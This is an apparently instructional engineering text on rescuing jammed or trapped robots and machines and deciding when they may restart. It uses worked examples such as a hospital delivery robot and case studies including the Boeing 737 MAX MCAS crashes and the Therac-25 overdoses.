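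If a porter now frees the robot, it accelerates at 200 / 40 = 5 m/s², ignoring friction, and reaches its target speed in a tenth of a second. The proportional term then turns negative, but the integral term outweighs it and keeps the motors at full force. After another tenth of a second, the robot passes 1.0 m/s, twice its target. Without a separate speed limit, it would peak at about 2.4 m/s roughly one second after its release.

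The overshoot is so large because a speed difference added up over time is a distance. In ten seconds at 0.5 m/s the robot should have covered 5 metres, and the integral term does not return to zero until it has made up all 5. Designers have several remedies, which differ greatly in their effect:

| Remedy | Push at the moment of release | Highest speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 N | 2.4 m/s |
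| Integral term stops growing when the motors reach their limit | 200 N | 1.7 m/s |
| Integral term capped at 20 N | 70 N | 0.65 m/s |
| Software detects the jam and sets the target speed and integral term to zero | 0 N | 0 m/s |

The remedy in the second row is standard, but it does not reduce the first push. The integral term stops at 150 N, which together with the proportional 50 N is still full force. A cap of 20 N works much better, leaving the robot with only about a fourteenth as much energy at its highest speed. However, the lower cap slows the robot on ramps. Climbing a five-degree slope takes about 42 N, so the proportional term has to supply the other 22 N, which it does only when the robot is 0.22 m/s below its target speed. A designer can avoid this by calculating the slope force from a tilt sensor and adding it separately.

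Setting everything to zero depends on detecting the jam. If a monitor responds within half a second, the integral term reaches only 12.5 N.

An emergency stop can make windup worse if it cuts power to the motors but leaves the control software running with its old target. After five minutes, the integral term in this example would be 7,500 N. The robot would stand harmlessly until somebody restored power, then start at full force. Any loss of drive power should therefore clear the integral term and the target speed.

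### Paths that follow the clock

Many machines follow a path that sets a target position for every moment, and the target keeps moving even when the machine is stuck. If the hospital robot's path advances at 0.25 m/s and the robot is stuck for eight seconds, its target is 2 metres ahead when it comes free. A controller that commands 1 m/s for every metre of distance then commands 2 m/s, eight times the planned speed. Capping the integral term does not prevent this, because the command comes from the robot's current distance to the target.

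A speed limit slows the robot, but the robot then takes longer to catch up with its moving target. At 0.5 m/s it gains 0.25 m/s on the target, so it needs another eight seconds and 4 metres to catch up. It may also leave the planned route. If the path turned a corner while the robot was stuck, the straight line to the target can run through a wall or the porter standing beside it.

The better remedy is to let the target advance only as the machine does. The target might wait whenever the robot falls more than 30 cm behind, so that on release the controller commands only 0.3 m/s. The software can also discard the old path and plan a new one. Dietrich (2022), in *Robot Collision Recovery and Prevention*, shows such a routine for an industrial arm. After a collision, it reports a fault, stops the movement and clears the stored path before moving the arm to a known position. The cell's controller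 must also register the fault so that it does not send the arm new commands during the recovery.

According to Dietrich, some engineers want a trained technician to steer a robot arm back after every crash, while others prefer an automatic routine because the technician may be hours away. He says the choice should depend on a safety analysis, but rules out automatic movement when an arm has left its permitted zone. It also makes sense to rule it out after any collision in which the arm could be pressing on a person.

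An arm can leave its path without a collision. ABB's *Operating manual* (2021) for the OmniCore robot controller explains that an arm often slips off its path when its motors lose power. If it has slipped only a little, it moves back slowly when an operator presses the start button. If it has slipped further, the operator must choose whether to return it to the path, send it straight to the next programmed point or cancel the program. The manual warns that "there is no way to predict the exact return movement", so even a technician who has memorised the normal path can be standing in the way. The program resumes at its full programmed speed as soon as the arm is back.

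### When rescuers move the machine

Rescuers usually have to move a trapped machine to free it, and its software may not register the move. The software then continues as if the robot were still in its old position, which roboticists call the kidnapped robot problem.

The hospital robot is prone to this problem because a slipping wheel has already made its stored position wrong. If the slip has put the robot 4 metres too far along the corridor on its map, and the porter sets it down 3 metres behind the door frame, the stored position is 7 metres wrong. The wheel sensors don't register movement while the porter carries the robot, and they wouldn't register it if he rolled the robot with the power off.

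Many robots correct their estimated position by comparing laser measurements with a map. A widely used method, the particle filter, keeps thousands of guesses about the position, shifts each one according to the wheel sensors, and gives more weight to those that fit the laser measurements. This works well while the guesses cluster around the true position. After a "kidnapping", in which the robot is moved without its sensors tracking the move, all the guesses may be far from the true position, and the filter can only select the least inaccurate one.

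The usual cure is to scatter new guesses across the whole map when the fit suddenly gets worse. The filter keeps a short-term average of the fit, *w*fast, and a long-term average, *w*slow, and replaces a share of the guesses equal to

*p* = max(0, 1 − *w*fast / *w*slow)

If the fit drops to a fifth of its usual value, the filter replaces 80% of its guesses about the robot's position. This often finds the right place within seconds. But hospital corridors look alike, and the filter may settle on an identical doorway one floor up or ten metres along, where the fit is also excellent. A coded label at each door can identify the correct location, or a member of staff can confirm it on a screen.

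After somebody moves a robot, it cannot rely on anything tied to its map, such as a ban on approaching a staircase, until it has worked out where it is. The software should therefore mark the position as unknown after any period in which somebody could have moved the robot, even if the old position still looks plausible.

Robot arms can lose their position too. *Movement Without Drive Power*, instructions from the light-arm maker Universal Robots, allows people to force a joint against its brake in an emergency. It limits the turn to 160 degrees so that the arm can find its original position afterwards.

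### Deaths while people were clearing faults

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a study for NIOSH, the federal workplace safety research institute, reports 41 deaths found in the official US census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot struck or crushed the person while moving under its own power, and 34 involved robots fixed in one place.

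At least 24 of the 41 deaths (58.5%) happened during maintenance. The census describes the task in 17 of these 24 cases, and in 12 of them the worker was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These short interventions account for at least 29% of the deaths. Layne treats such shares as lower bounds because many descriptions are brief. The share of descriptions that mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but he points out that the later descriptions are also more detailed, so the rise doesn't prove that maintenance became more dangerous.

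The total is uncertain as well. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reports an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne's count in a shorter period. The counts may differ partly because they used different definitions of a robot. Layne searched for keywords, kept only cases whose descriptions confirmed that a robot was involved, and believes he may have missed some. By either count, robots killed an average of fewer than three people a year in the United States, too few to show a trend.

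Lee and colleagues found that 31% of the 369 accidents in Korea injured hands or fingers, 24% the head or face, and 22% the neck, shoulders or chest. Many of the victims must have had much more than a hand inside the machine. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to OSHA, calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands, feet and other extremities.

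A machine with no defect can still kill the person trying to free it, as happened at a water bottling plant on 9 December 2015. Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes the accident, using preliminary data. FACE investigates deaths at work. The plant's driverless forklifts navigated using lasers and reflectors. If a forklift's sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the obstacle.

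The obstacle that stopped the forklift was often a long strip of plastic pallet wrapping that had torn during loading, stuck to the forks and hung down in front of the sensors. The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop before they removed anything. The forklift would then stay stopped until someone reset it. Without the emergency stop, it resumed its task as soon as the obstacle was gone.

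The victim was a 45-year-old dock coordinator who had worked at the plant for about a year. Shortly after an alarm sounded, a colleague heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw him slumped over a forklift. When the forklift began to move again, the colleague ran over and triggered the emergency stop. The man had severe chest and jaw injuries, and doctors at a hospital pronounced him dead.

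Investigators believe the man had bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered, to reach a strip of plastic. When he pulled the strip away, the sensors no longer detected an obstacle, and the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover. Signs on the forklift warned workers not to stand under raised forks. The forklift also had an emergency stop button and a rope pull on each side.

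The Washington State FACE Program reports that after the accident, the company trained its staff to trigger the emergency stop first and then remove the plastic with a long-handled cutting tool. The tool is the stronger measure because it keeps people out from under the forks even when they forget to press the emergency stop. Neither change altered the forklift's automatic restart. Sturdier pallet wrapping would have removed most of the reasons to go near the forks.

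OSHA's manual for inspectors describes a similar accident in which a technician cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled that the way was clear, and the robot started moving again and struck the technician.

### The order of a rescue

When the machine holds nobody and switching it off drops nothing, rescuers should work in this order:

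1. Keep clear. Stay out of the machine's reach, trigger the emergency stop, and work out which way each part would move if it came free.
2. Isolate every source of energy and lock it out.
3. Release or block stored energy, then check that the machine is really dead.
4. Free the machine from a position outside its likely path.
5. Account for everyone before anybody removes a lock.

The middle steps follow OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US standard for servicing machines. It requires workers to know the type and amount of energy in a machine before they shut it down. They then disconnect the machine from each energy source, lock each disconnecting device, make stored energy safe and verify the result. If energy can build up again, as when a leaking valve refills a cylinder, they must keep checking until the work is done.

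The standard counts unjamming as servicing. It exempts minor jobs done during normal production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Pulling plastic from under raised forks every day is routine, but it doesn't qualify because the worker has no such protection.

An emergency stop button does not meet the isolation requirement. The standard excludes push buttons and selector switches because they act only through the control circuit, where a fault or another person can undo them. A disconnecting switch physically breaks the supply, and a lock keeps the switch off until the person with the key removes it. If several people go in, each should attach a personal lock so that the power stays off until the last person is out. The four workers who entered the robot station at Ajin USA in 2016 had no locks to do this.

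Workers verify the isolation by trying to start the machine. Under Keene State College's lockout procedure, they first make sure everyone is in a safe position, because the machine could start if the isolation has failed, and then press the normal start button. Afterwards they should return the control to "off", or the machine may start when the power comes back.

Battery-powered robots carry their energy source, so there is no wall switch to lock. For equipment with a mains plug, the standard accepts unplugging if the plug stays under the exclusive control of the person doing the work. A designer could similarly fit the hospital robot with a key in the battery circuit that the porter pulls out and keeps in his pocket until he has finished.

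Time pressure is the main obstacle to following these procedures. If a line jams 20 times a shift and each lockout takes four minutes, production stops for 80 minutes. OSHA's manual for inspectors lists pressure to resume work among the sources of robot accidents, because people in a hurry skip steps and overlook colleagues. A single switch beside the access gate that isolates all energy sources shortens the procedure without making it less safe. Reducing the number of jams saves more time than speeding up the lockouts.

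Before workers remove the locks, the standard requires them to inspect the area, clear away tools and other loose items, and check that the machine's parts are intact. Accounting for everyone means seeing each person outside the machine's reach, because someone inside a noisy cell may not hear a shout.

### When the machine is holding a person

If someone is trapped, isolating the robot from all its energy sources can delay the rescue or make it impossible. An arm's brakes can hold it against a person as firmly as the motors did, and some brakes need electricity to release.

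ABB's *Operating manual* (2020) for emergencies begins with the emergency stop, which cuts the power to the motors. The rescuers then find the brake release unit, on the robot or its controller, and press and hold the button for one joint. The brake clamps again as soon as they let go. They move the arm off the person, get medical help and clear the cell so that nobody else gets hurt. A later edition, ABB's *Operating manual* (2021), adds that the brake release needs power from the controller or an external source. Locking out the whole controller first therefore disables the brake release unless an external source powers it. According to an older ABB manual, human strength may not be enough to move any robot when the brake release is disabled.

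Opening the wrong brake can injure the person further. Suppose an arm weighs 60 kg, its centre of mass is 1 metre from the shoulder joint, and it lies across somebody's chest 1.5 metres from that joint. While the brake holds, it may carry most of the weight. When it opens, the arm presses on the chest with

60 × 9.81 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 390 N

which is like a 40 kg load. ABB warns that joints may move quickly and unexpectedly when the brakes open, and that people can move only small robots by hand. For larger ones the rescuers need an overhead crane or something similar, and they should have it in place before they open a brake. If the arm pins the person sideways against a post, it is usually safer to open the joint that swings the arm horizontally, because gravity doesn't act on that movement.

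The joints of a Universal Robots arm contain friction clutches, so rescuers can push the arm away without power if they push hard enough. Schneider Electric's *Residual Risks* tells users to provide a way to release the brakes when the motors are dead, placed so that one person can reach it and move the robot by hand. It also warns that the robot may sag when the brakes open.

Rescuers should avoid using the machine's own motors to back it away, unless someone who knows the machine can see the whole person and control the movement directly. These methods help only if someone on site knows them. Posch recounts that when a robot arm pinned Kenji Urada in 1981, his colleagues could only watch until somebody managed to cut the power. Posting a procedure on the wall beside the cell and holding a yearly drill with a dummy would cost very little.

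### When switching off drops the load

Some machines need power to hold up a load. A suction gripper drops its load when the vacuum fails, and a hydraulic lift may sink when the pump stops. Rescuers have to support the load before they isolate these machines. They lower it with the machine's own controls if these still work, or hold it up with props or a hoist. Then they switch off the machine and apply the locks. OSHA's lockout standard allows for this by requiring an orderly shutdown that creates no additional danger.

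If the load hangs over a person, the rescuers have to support it before they touch anything else, including the emergency stop. To keep the load from dropping when power fails, designers can fit a valve that traps the vacuum or hydraulic fluid. But the trapped vacuum or pressure stores energy that somebody has to release later.

A balancing humanoid needs a sling around its body before anyone switches it off. Because it may swing its legs while hanging, rescuers should leave the sling just slack, keep away from the legs and cut the power before lifting.

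### Immobilising a driverless car

A firefighter at a crash usually turns off the ignition, puts the car in park and takes the key. A driverless car may have no key, and it has no driver who can promise to keep it still. If the car is electric, it is silent even when it is ready to drive.

After the Cruise accident in 2023, emergency crews reached the scene within eight minutes. According to Koopman, they used the car's voice link to ask Cruise's remote centre to immobilise the car so that they could free the woman underneath. Cruise's local contractors arrived between 10 and 45 minutes after the crash. Crews therefore cannot count on a technician being there when they arrive, and the voice link works only if the network is up and someone answers.

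Wheel chocks work without a network. Crews can approach from the side, put chocks in front of and behind a wheel, and then call the company. Chocks hold a slowly creeping vehicle better than one that accelerates hard, so crews still need to remove the drive power. Many electric cars have a marked cable that responders can cut to disconnect the high-voltage battery. This may also disable the voice link or electric door handles, so it's worth opening the doors and finishing the call before cutting it.

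The order of steps matters most when someone is under a wheel. A jack under the car's body may lift the body 10 cm or more before the wheel leaves the ground, because the suspension extends. Crews can strap the wheel to the body before jacking so that they rise together. As the car rises, crews fill the gap beneath it with blocks so that it can't fall back.

California requires companies that test driverless cars to give emergency services a plan that explains how to reach a remote operator, tell whether the car is driving itself, turn off self-driving and remove the car from the road safely. Such plans are useful only if crews can recall them at night beside an unfamiliar car. Putting the cut-off in the same place on every make, marked with the same symbol, would help more than a separate manual for each.

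### Help from passers-by

Pavement robots often get stuck on kerbs or in snow, and strangers push them free. They save the company a trip, but they have had no training, carry no locks, and can judge the machine only by how it looks. Several natural assumptions about it can be wrong:

| What a helper may assume | What may be true |
|---|---|
| It has stopped, so it is off | The motors are pushing at full force against the kerb |
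| It can see me | Its sensors do not cover the space beside the wheels or under the body |
| Somebody is watching through the camera | The robot has asked for help, but no operator has answered yet |
| It will carry on normally once it is free | Its position is wrong, or its target has moved several metres ahead |
| It is light, like a toy | A 40 kg robot can trap fingers or injure a back |

A helper may well stand in front of the robot to pull it over the kerb. This is the worst place to stand if the integral term has wound up, because a push of 200 N would move the 40 kg robot across a 30 cm gap in about a third of a second.

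The designer has to make the machine safe for people who hold these beliefs, since no company can train every pedestrian. Software that detects a jam should set the drive force to zero before anyone arrives, and keep it there while a tilt sensor or the wheels detect that someone is handling the robot. A light or spoken message can tell people that they may push, but it should come on only when a measurement shows that the motors have no power. A signal triggered by the software's stop request alone could lead someone to touch a live machine.

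If a robot's brakes clamp when the power goes off, a passer-by cannot roll it and has to drag or lift it. If the brakes release instead, the robot may roll into the road. A handle that releases the brakes only while the helper squeezes it solves both problems on level ground, and on a slope the robot stops when the helper lets go. The handle should be at the back, so that the helper is out of the robot's way when it comes free.

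## Deciding when the machine may start again

Once a machine is free and nobody is within its reach, machinery safety standards require two deliberate acts before it moves: a reset and then a separate start command. Whoever presses reset confirms that the danger has gone, but someone must still decide that the machine should work now and give the start command. On a production line these may be two people, such as a technician who has just repaired one robot and an operator who can see the other four.

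### The latch as a state machine

A state machine is a list of the states a controller can be in and the events that move it between them. Three states are enough here: running, latched stop and ready.

| State | Event | Next state | Main standard behind the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | A person or a sensor demands a stop | Latched stop | ISO 13850 for emergency stops, ISO 13849-1 for protective stops |
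| Latched stop | Somebody gives a start command | Latched stop | IEC 60204-1 |
| Latched stop | Somebody releases the emergency stop button | Latched stop | ISO 13850 |
| Latched stop | Somebody presses reset while a stop demand remains | Latched stop | ISO 13849-1 |
| Latched stop | Somebody presses reset after every stop demand has gone | Ready, without movement | ISO 13849-1 |
| Ready | A new start command arrives | Running | ISO 13849-1, IEC 60204-1 |
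| Any | Power fails and returns | Latched stop | IEC 60204-1, ISO 14118 |

ISO 14118 deals specifically with unexpected start-up. For the last row, the standards require only that the machine does not start dangerously when power returns, and a latched stop is the simplest way to ensure that.

Two common design errors defeat the scheme. The first is a start command that never ends. If the hospital robot's route planner keeps sending "drive to ward 4" throughout the stop, the robot moves off as soon as a porter resets it. The controller should accept only a start command that begins after the reset. The second is a reset button that keeps working for as long as it is pressed. If somebody tapes the button down, or its contacts stick, the controller automatically clears every new stop. The usual remedy is to make the controller respond when the button is released, so a permanently pressed button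 does nothing.

A latch can also be lost if the controller keeps it only in working memory, because switching the robot off and on erases it. Staff soon discover that this is quicker than looking for the cause of the fault. The controller should store the latch in memory that survives a power cut.

In the Siemens humanoid cell, Ding and colleagues keep every stop in force until an operator has cleared the light curtain or released the emergency stop, and then acknowledged the stop on a screen. The rule that a reset must not move the robot is harder to apply to a balancing robot, because its joints are never completely still. A workable rule might require the feet to stay in place and the hands to stay within a few centimetres of their starting position, with a monitor checking both.

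### The duties in the EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes most of these rules law for machines sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it also repeals the 2006 machinery directive. A Northern Ireland Assembly note on a 2026 amendment still gives that date. A table by the consultancy IBF Solutions shows that the date was corrected from 14 January, so older guides may give the earlier one. The regulation excludes aircraft and ordinary motor vehicles, so it does not govern robotaxis.

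A machine may start, or restart after a stoppage, "whatever the cause", only when somebody deliberately operates a control provided for the purpose. A different control may be used for the restart, though, if this creates no hazardous situation. The stop control must always take priority over the start control. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not itself restart the machine.

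The regulation also covers people the operator can't see. From every control position, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. The manufacturer may rely on a warning signal only if neither is possible, and the signal must give people time to leave or prevent the start. Suppose a technician is kneeling at the back of a robot cell, 8 metres from the gate. If she needs 3 seconds to understand the signal and get up, and walks at 1 metre per second, the warning has to last at least 11 seconds.

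Under a separate rule, losing or regaining power or the network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly, drop what it is holding, or fail to stop after receiving a stop command. The 2006 directive has a similar rule for the power supply but does not mention the network.

A workshop saw can meet the power rule with one contactor. Pressing the start button sends current through the contactor's coil, which closes the contactor, and one of its contacts keeps the coil powered after the user lets go. A power cut opens the contactor, and when the power returns, the coil stays unpowered until somebody presses start again. A robot needs the same behaviour in software, so its controller has to boot into the latched state, whatever the robot was doing when the power failed.

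These duties apply whether or not a machine uses AI, but the rules specific to AI are less settled. The Social Europe opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable duties and gave the Commission until August 2028 to write replacements. The delay matters most for machines that rely on a learned vision system to confirm that the danger zone is empty.

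### Six checks before resumption

A state machine controls the order of the button presses but can't determine whether pressing them is wise. The checks below use the hospital robot as an example, and each builds on the ones before it.

1. Find the cause and remove it. Here there are two causes, the door frame that held the wheel and the wrong position that the slipping wheel produced. If nobody can find a cause, assume that it is still there.
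2. Account for everyone who may have been near the machine. The porter who freed the wheel has to be standing where the robot cannot reach him.
3. Re-establish the position and the load. The robot has to locate itself again, and somebody has to confirm that the medicines are in their compartment and still cold if they need to be.
4. Discard old commands, including the stored path, the integral term in the speed controller and any messages waiting in the network.
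5. Ask whether anyone still wants the task done. A nurse may have fetched the medicines half an hour ago, in which case a second delivery could lead to a double dose.
6. Renew the permission to proceed. It has to come from somebody who is entitled to give it and knows the results of the other checks.

The third check needs care because software often records what the robot attempted as if it had succeeded. Gao and colleagues distinguish attempts from successes in their example of a robot picking up a mug. The task record lists the grasp as attempted, and a closed gripper is not enough to list it as secure. After a stoppage, every entry based only on an attempt should count as unknown. If the robot stopped halfway through unloading, someone may need to count the boxes.

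A check that nobody is near the robot also goes out of date. Suppose somebody walks past the stopped robot every two minutes on average, at random times. If a minute passes between the check and the restart, the chance that someone new has arrived is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Someone therefore has to search for people early, so that the technician can work safely, and again just before the restart.

In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for automation engineers, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard and points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised. If the pharmacy cancels a delivery, the robot stops even though it is working properly and the corridor ahead is empty. It would pass an automatic health check at once, but it is no longer authorised to continue.

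The person who permits a restart also needs enough information to know when to refuse. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover to a human state the machine's condition, the hazard it detected, the active task, its limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. It also recommends keeping a record of who held control, when this changed and whether the recipient took over. Without such a record, a remote operator and a porter may each assume the other has checked under the robot.

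### When a machine may resume by itself

Going through six checks after every stop would make many machines useless. A delivery robot may pause 200 times a day because somebody walks in front of it. The European Union allows a machine in automatic mode to restart automatically if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The most familiar example is the monitored stop. When a person enters the robot's workspace, the robot makes a category 2 stop, in which its motors stay powered and a monitor checks for movement. When the person leaves, the robot resumes its work.

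This is acceptable because most of the checks are already met. The cause is known to be the person, the robot has not moved, slipped or lost its load, and its task was interrupted only seconds ago. The system still has to confirm that the person has gone, and whether it can do so depends on what the sensor measures.

A light curtain detects a person only while he is crossing it. Once he is through, the beams are clear again, even though he is now standing beside the robot. Clear beams therefore cannot justify an automatic restart if there is room for a person behind the curtain. A laser scanner that covers the whole floor of the cell can justify an automatic restart because it detects a person who is still inside, provided that no machine part or stack of boxes hides him. The forklift at the bottling plant resumed automatically, relying on sensors that did not cover the space under its forks.

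The pause should also become a latched stop, with no automatic resumption, if the monitor detects that the arm crept during the stop, if the robot touched somebody, or if the person stays for ten minutes.

### A telepresence robot that restarted its own arms

*Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (Schwarz, Lenz and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that went much further. A University of Bonn team built it for a competition in which a person in another room saw through the robot's cameras and worked with its two arms and hands. The team was not allowed to touch the robot during a run of up to 25 minutes, so a single arm that stayed switched off could have lost them the prize.

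Each arm had its own safety system, which stopped it when it detected an unsafe situation, such as hitting something at speed. The team changed the arm's firmware so that an observer program could restart it, which the program did after every stop unless somebody had triggered the manual emergency stop. This in effect reversed the latch, since a person had to act to keep the arm stopped. While an arm restarted, the operator saw a three-dimensional model of it, which meant they should wait. The arm then moved gradually to match the operator's current pose to avoid a sudden jump.

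It worked well in competition. Over three runs, the arms paused ten times because commands arrived late. Seven of these pauses happened in the qualifying round, before the team began sending arm commands over both radio networks. The arms also shut down three times because of excessive force, twice against a box of stones and once while the operator was putting a canister back on a table. Recovery succeeded immediately in two of these cases. In the third, the wrist was still pressing against the box, which prevented the restart until the operator lowered the robot's torso. The team won with full marks in under six minutes.

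All thirteen stops had harmless causes, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if an arm hit somebody. If one stop in ten had involved a person, there would still have been a 25% chance that none of the thirteen did. The observer program did not establish what the arm had hit. The protection came from the human operator, who could see the scene, and from a support crew who watched the camera pictures and could abort the run. In a care home at night, with one operator and no crew, the same program would be hard to justify.

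A compromise is to treat the two kinds of stop differently. If the arm stopped because commands arrived late, it has touched nothing and can resume by itself once the link has been steady for a while. If it stopped because of excessive force, the operator should look at the point of contact and confirm that the arm may move. In the competition, this would have meant three confirmations, taking perhaps ten seconds in all.

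### Handing control back from a safety controller

In many robots, a complex program does the work and a simple one is ready to take over to keep the machine safe. The complex program may be a learned controller that nobody can fully verify. The simple one might only brake and stand still. A monitor switches to the simple program before the machine reaches a state where that program could no longer prevent harm. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. The switch to the simple program has received far more attention than the switch back, which is a restart.

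Take the hospital robot approaching a person at speed *v*, at a distance *d*. Its spare distance is

*h* = *d* − *v* × *t*_r − *v*² / (2*a*)

where *t*_r is the reaction time and *a* the braking deceleration. At 0.8 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the robot needs 40 cm to stop. If the simple controller takes over when *h* falls to 10 cm, it brings the robot to rest 10 cm from the person.

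Suppose the monitor returns control to the complex controller as soon as *h* is above 10 cm again. The robot is standing exactly at the threshold, so a distance sensor with random errors of 2 cm gives a reading above it about half the time. At 20 readings a second, the complex controller regains control within about a tenth of a second. It still hasn't recognised the person, so it accelerates, the simple controller brakes, and the robot creeps forward in small jerks.

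To prevent this, the monitor takes over when *h* < *h*₁ but returns control only when *h* > *h*₂, with *h*₂ set well above *h*₁. If *h*₂ is 30 cm, a reading would have to be wrong by ten times the usual error to return control by mistake. In practice, the person has to step back or the simple controller has to reverse the robot before the monitor returns control.

A margin alone is not enough, because people shift their weight and step back and forth. The monitor should wait until *h* has stayed above *h*₂ for a time τ, perhaps two seconds. During the wait, the complex controller can update its estimate of the robot's position, clear its old path and calculate commands, which the monitor checks but does not carry out. The monitor should return control only if those commands would also have kept the robot safe throughout the wait. This condition matters most when the takeover followed a software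 fault, because the software may still be faulty even when the person is far away.

Both settings have drawbacks. In a corridor where the robot never has more than 25 cm to spare, a 30 cm threshold prevents it from restarting without help. Waiting does not fix the fault, either. If the faulty controller brings the robot back to the limit within three seconds, a two-second wait allows twelve takeovers a minute. After, say, three takeovers in ten minutes, the monitor should latch the stop and call someone.

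### MCAS: acting again on the same false reading

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could act again after a waiting time, without checking any independent condition. This software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

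Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control columns, which turn the stabiliser back. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS could act again if the sensor still showed a steep angle. The designers had in effect treated each pilot correction as a reset. A second activation made sense if the sensor was right, but if it was wrong, the software repeated its error indefinitely. A pilot who undid only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement would, after five rounds, be as far out of trim as after one uncorrected activation.

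Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the first crash and published its final report in 2019. On 28 October 2018, technicians in Bali fitted a Lion Air aircraft with a replacement angle sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the stabiliser motor. When they switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so they flew the rest of the way turning the trim wheel by hand.

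The aircraft then went back into service with the fault still in it. The crew wrote in their report that instruments had disagreed, but not that they had needed to switch off the motor. Engineers in Jakarta worked on other components and released the aircraft. The next morning, its new crew countered MCAS more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

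On 10 March 2019, the same system brought down an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft with 157 people on board. According to Ethiopia's investigators, one sensor read 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off while the other read about 15. The crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. The flight recorder later shows two brief electric corrections, so they apparently switched the motor back on. About five seconds after the second correction, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft did not recover. The crew needed the motor to fly the aircraft, but restoring its power also restored the faulty function. A separate switch for MCAS would have let them use the motor with MCAS off.

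The redesigned MCAS has a latch and a limit on retries. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the software now compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. After MCAS acts on a steep angle, it cannot act again until the aircraft has returned to a low angle, which provides the margin that the first design lacked.

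### Therac-25: one key to continue

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the cases in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

The machine could stop in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset it completely. After a "treatment pause", which the designers intended for minor faults, the operator could press the P key, for "proceed", to continue treatment with the old settings. The operator could do this five times before the machine required a full reset. Its error messages were mostly the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain.

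In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine paused five seconds into a treatment and displayed a message saying it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P, and the same thing happened. She pressed it four times in all before the machine suspended the treatment. A technician found nothing wrong. AECL later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads.

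AECL couldn't reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that reported the position of a turntable, so it changed the design around that switch and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. It had no basis for that figure, because it admitted that it wasn't sure of the cause. The overdoses continued.

In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator corrected a typing error in the treatment settings so quickly that the software did not apply the whole change to the hardware. The machine fired a concentrated beam, then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54" and an underdose. The operator pressed P to continue. She could neither see nor hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up from the table when the second beam hit his arm, and he died five months later.

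Almost every check before resumption was missing. Nobody knew the cause, the operator couldn't see the patient, and the screen showed the wrong figure for the dose already delivered. After the corrections, any interruption involving the dose measurement led to a full suspension, and the operator had to enter all the settings again instead of pressing a single key. AECL also added hardware protection that did not depend on the software. An older model, the Therac-20, had a similar software error, but its hardware interlocks had kept it from harming anybody.

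### Why retries need a limit

Each restart on an uncured fault is another chance of harm. If the chance per restart is *p*, and the restarts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event in *n* restarts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5%, one restart looks tolerable, but 20 restarts give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The case for retrying is that many faults are temporary, such as a speck of dust on a sensor or a lost message. Suppose 90% of a robot's stops have a temporary cause, which each restart has an 80% chance of clearing, and the other 10% come from a lasting fault that no restart will fix. Each failed restart then makes it more likely that the fault is a lasting one.

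| Failed restarts so far | Chance that the fault is lasting | Chance of harm so far if the fault is uncured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 5% |
| 2 | 74% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 14% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 23% |
| 20 | practically certain | 64% |

Retrying brings little further benefit after the second attempt, while the danger keeps growing. In this example, a limit of two is sensible if the harm is minor and reversible. If the harm could be a crushed hand, even a first automatic retry at 5% would be indefensible.

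Retries also often differ. In an invented example from *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a grasping module retries a failed grasp with more force, while the navigation module is designed on the assumption that the robot will retreat to a safe place. An update then changes the retry to a different grasp, though the module's inputs stay the same. An engineer who set a limit for the old behaviour would have no obvious reason to revisit that limit. *ECM Contracts* proposes that every module declare how it recovers. However, its evidence from real software bugs supports other parts of the proposal, and it describes the recovery part as forward-looking.

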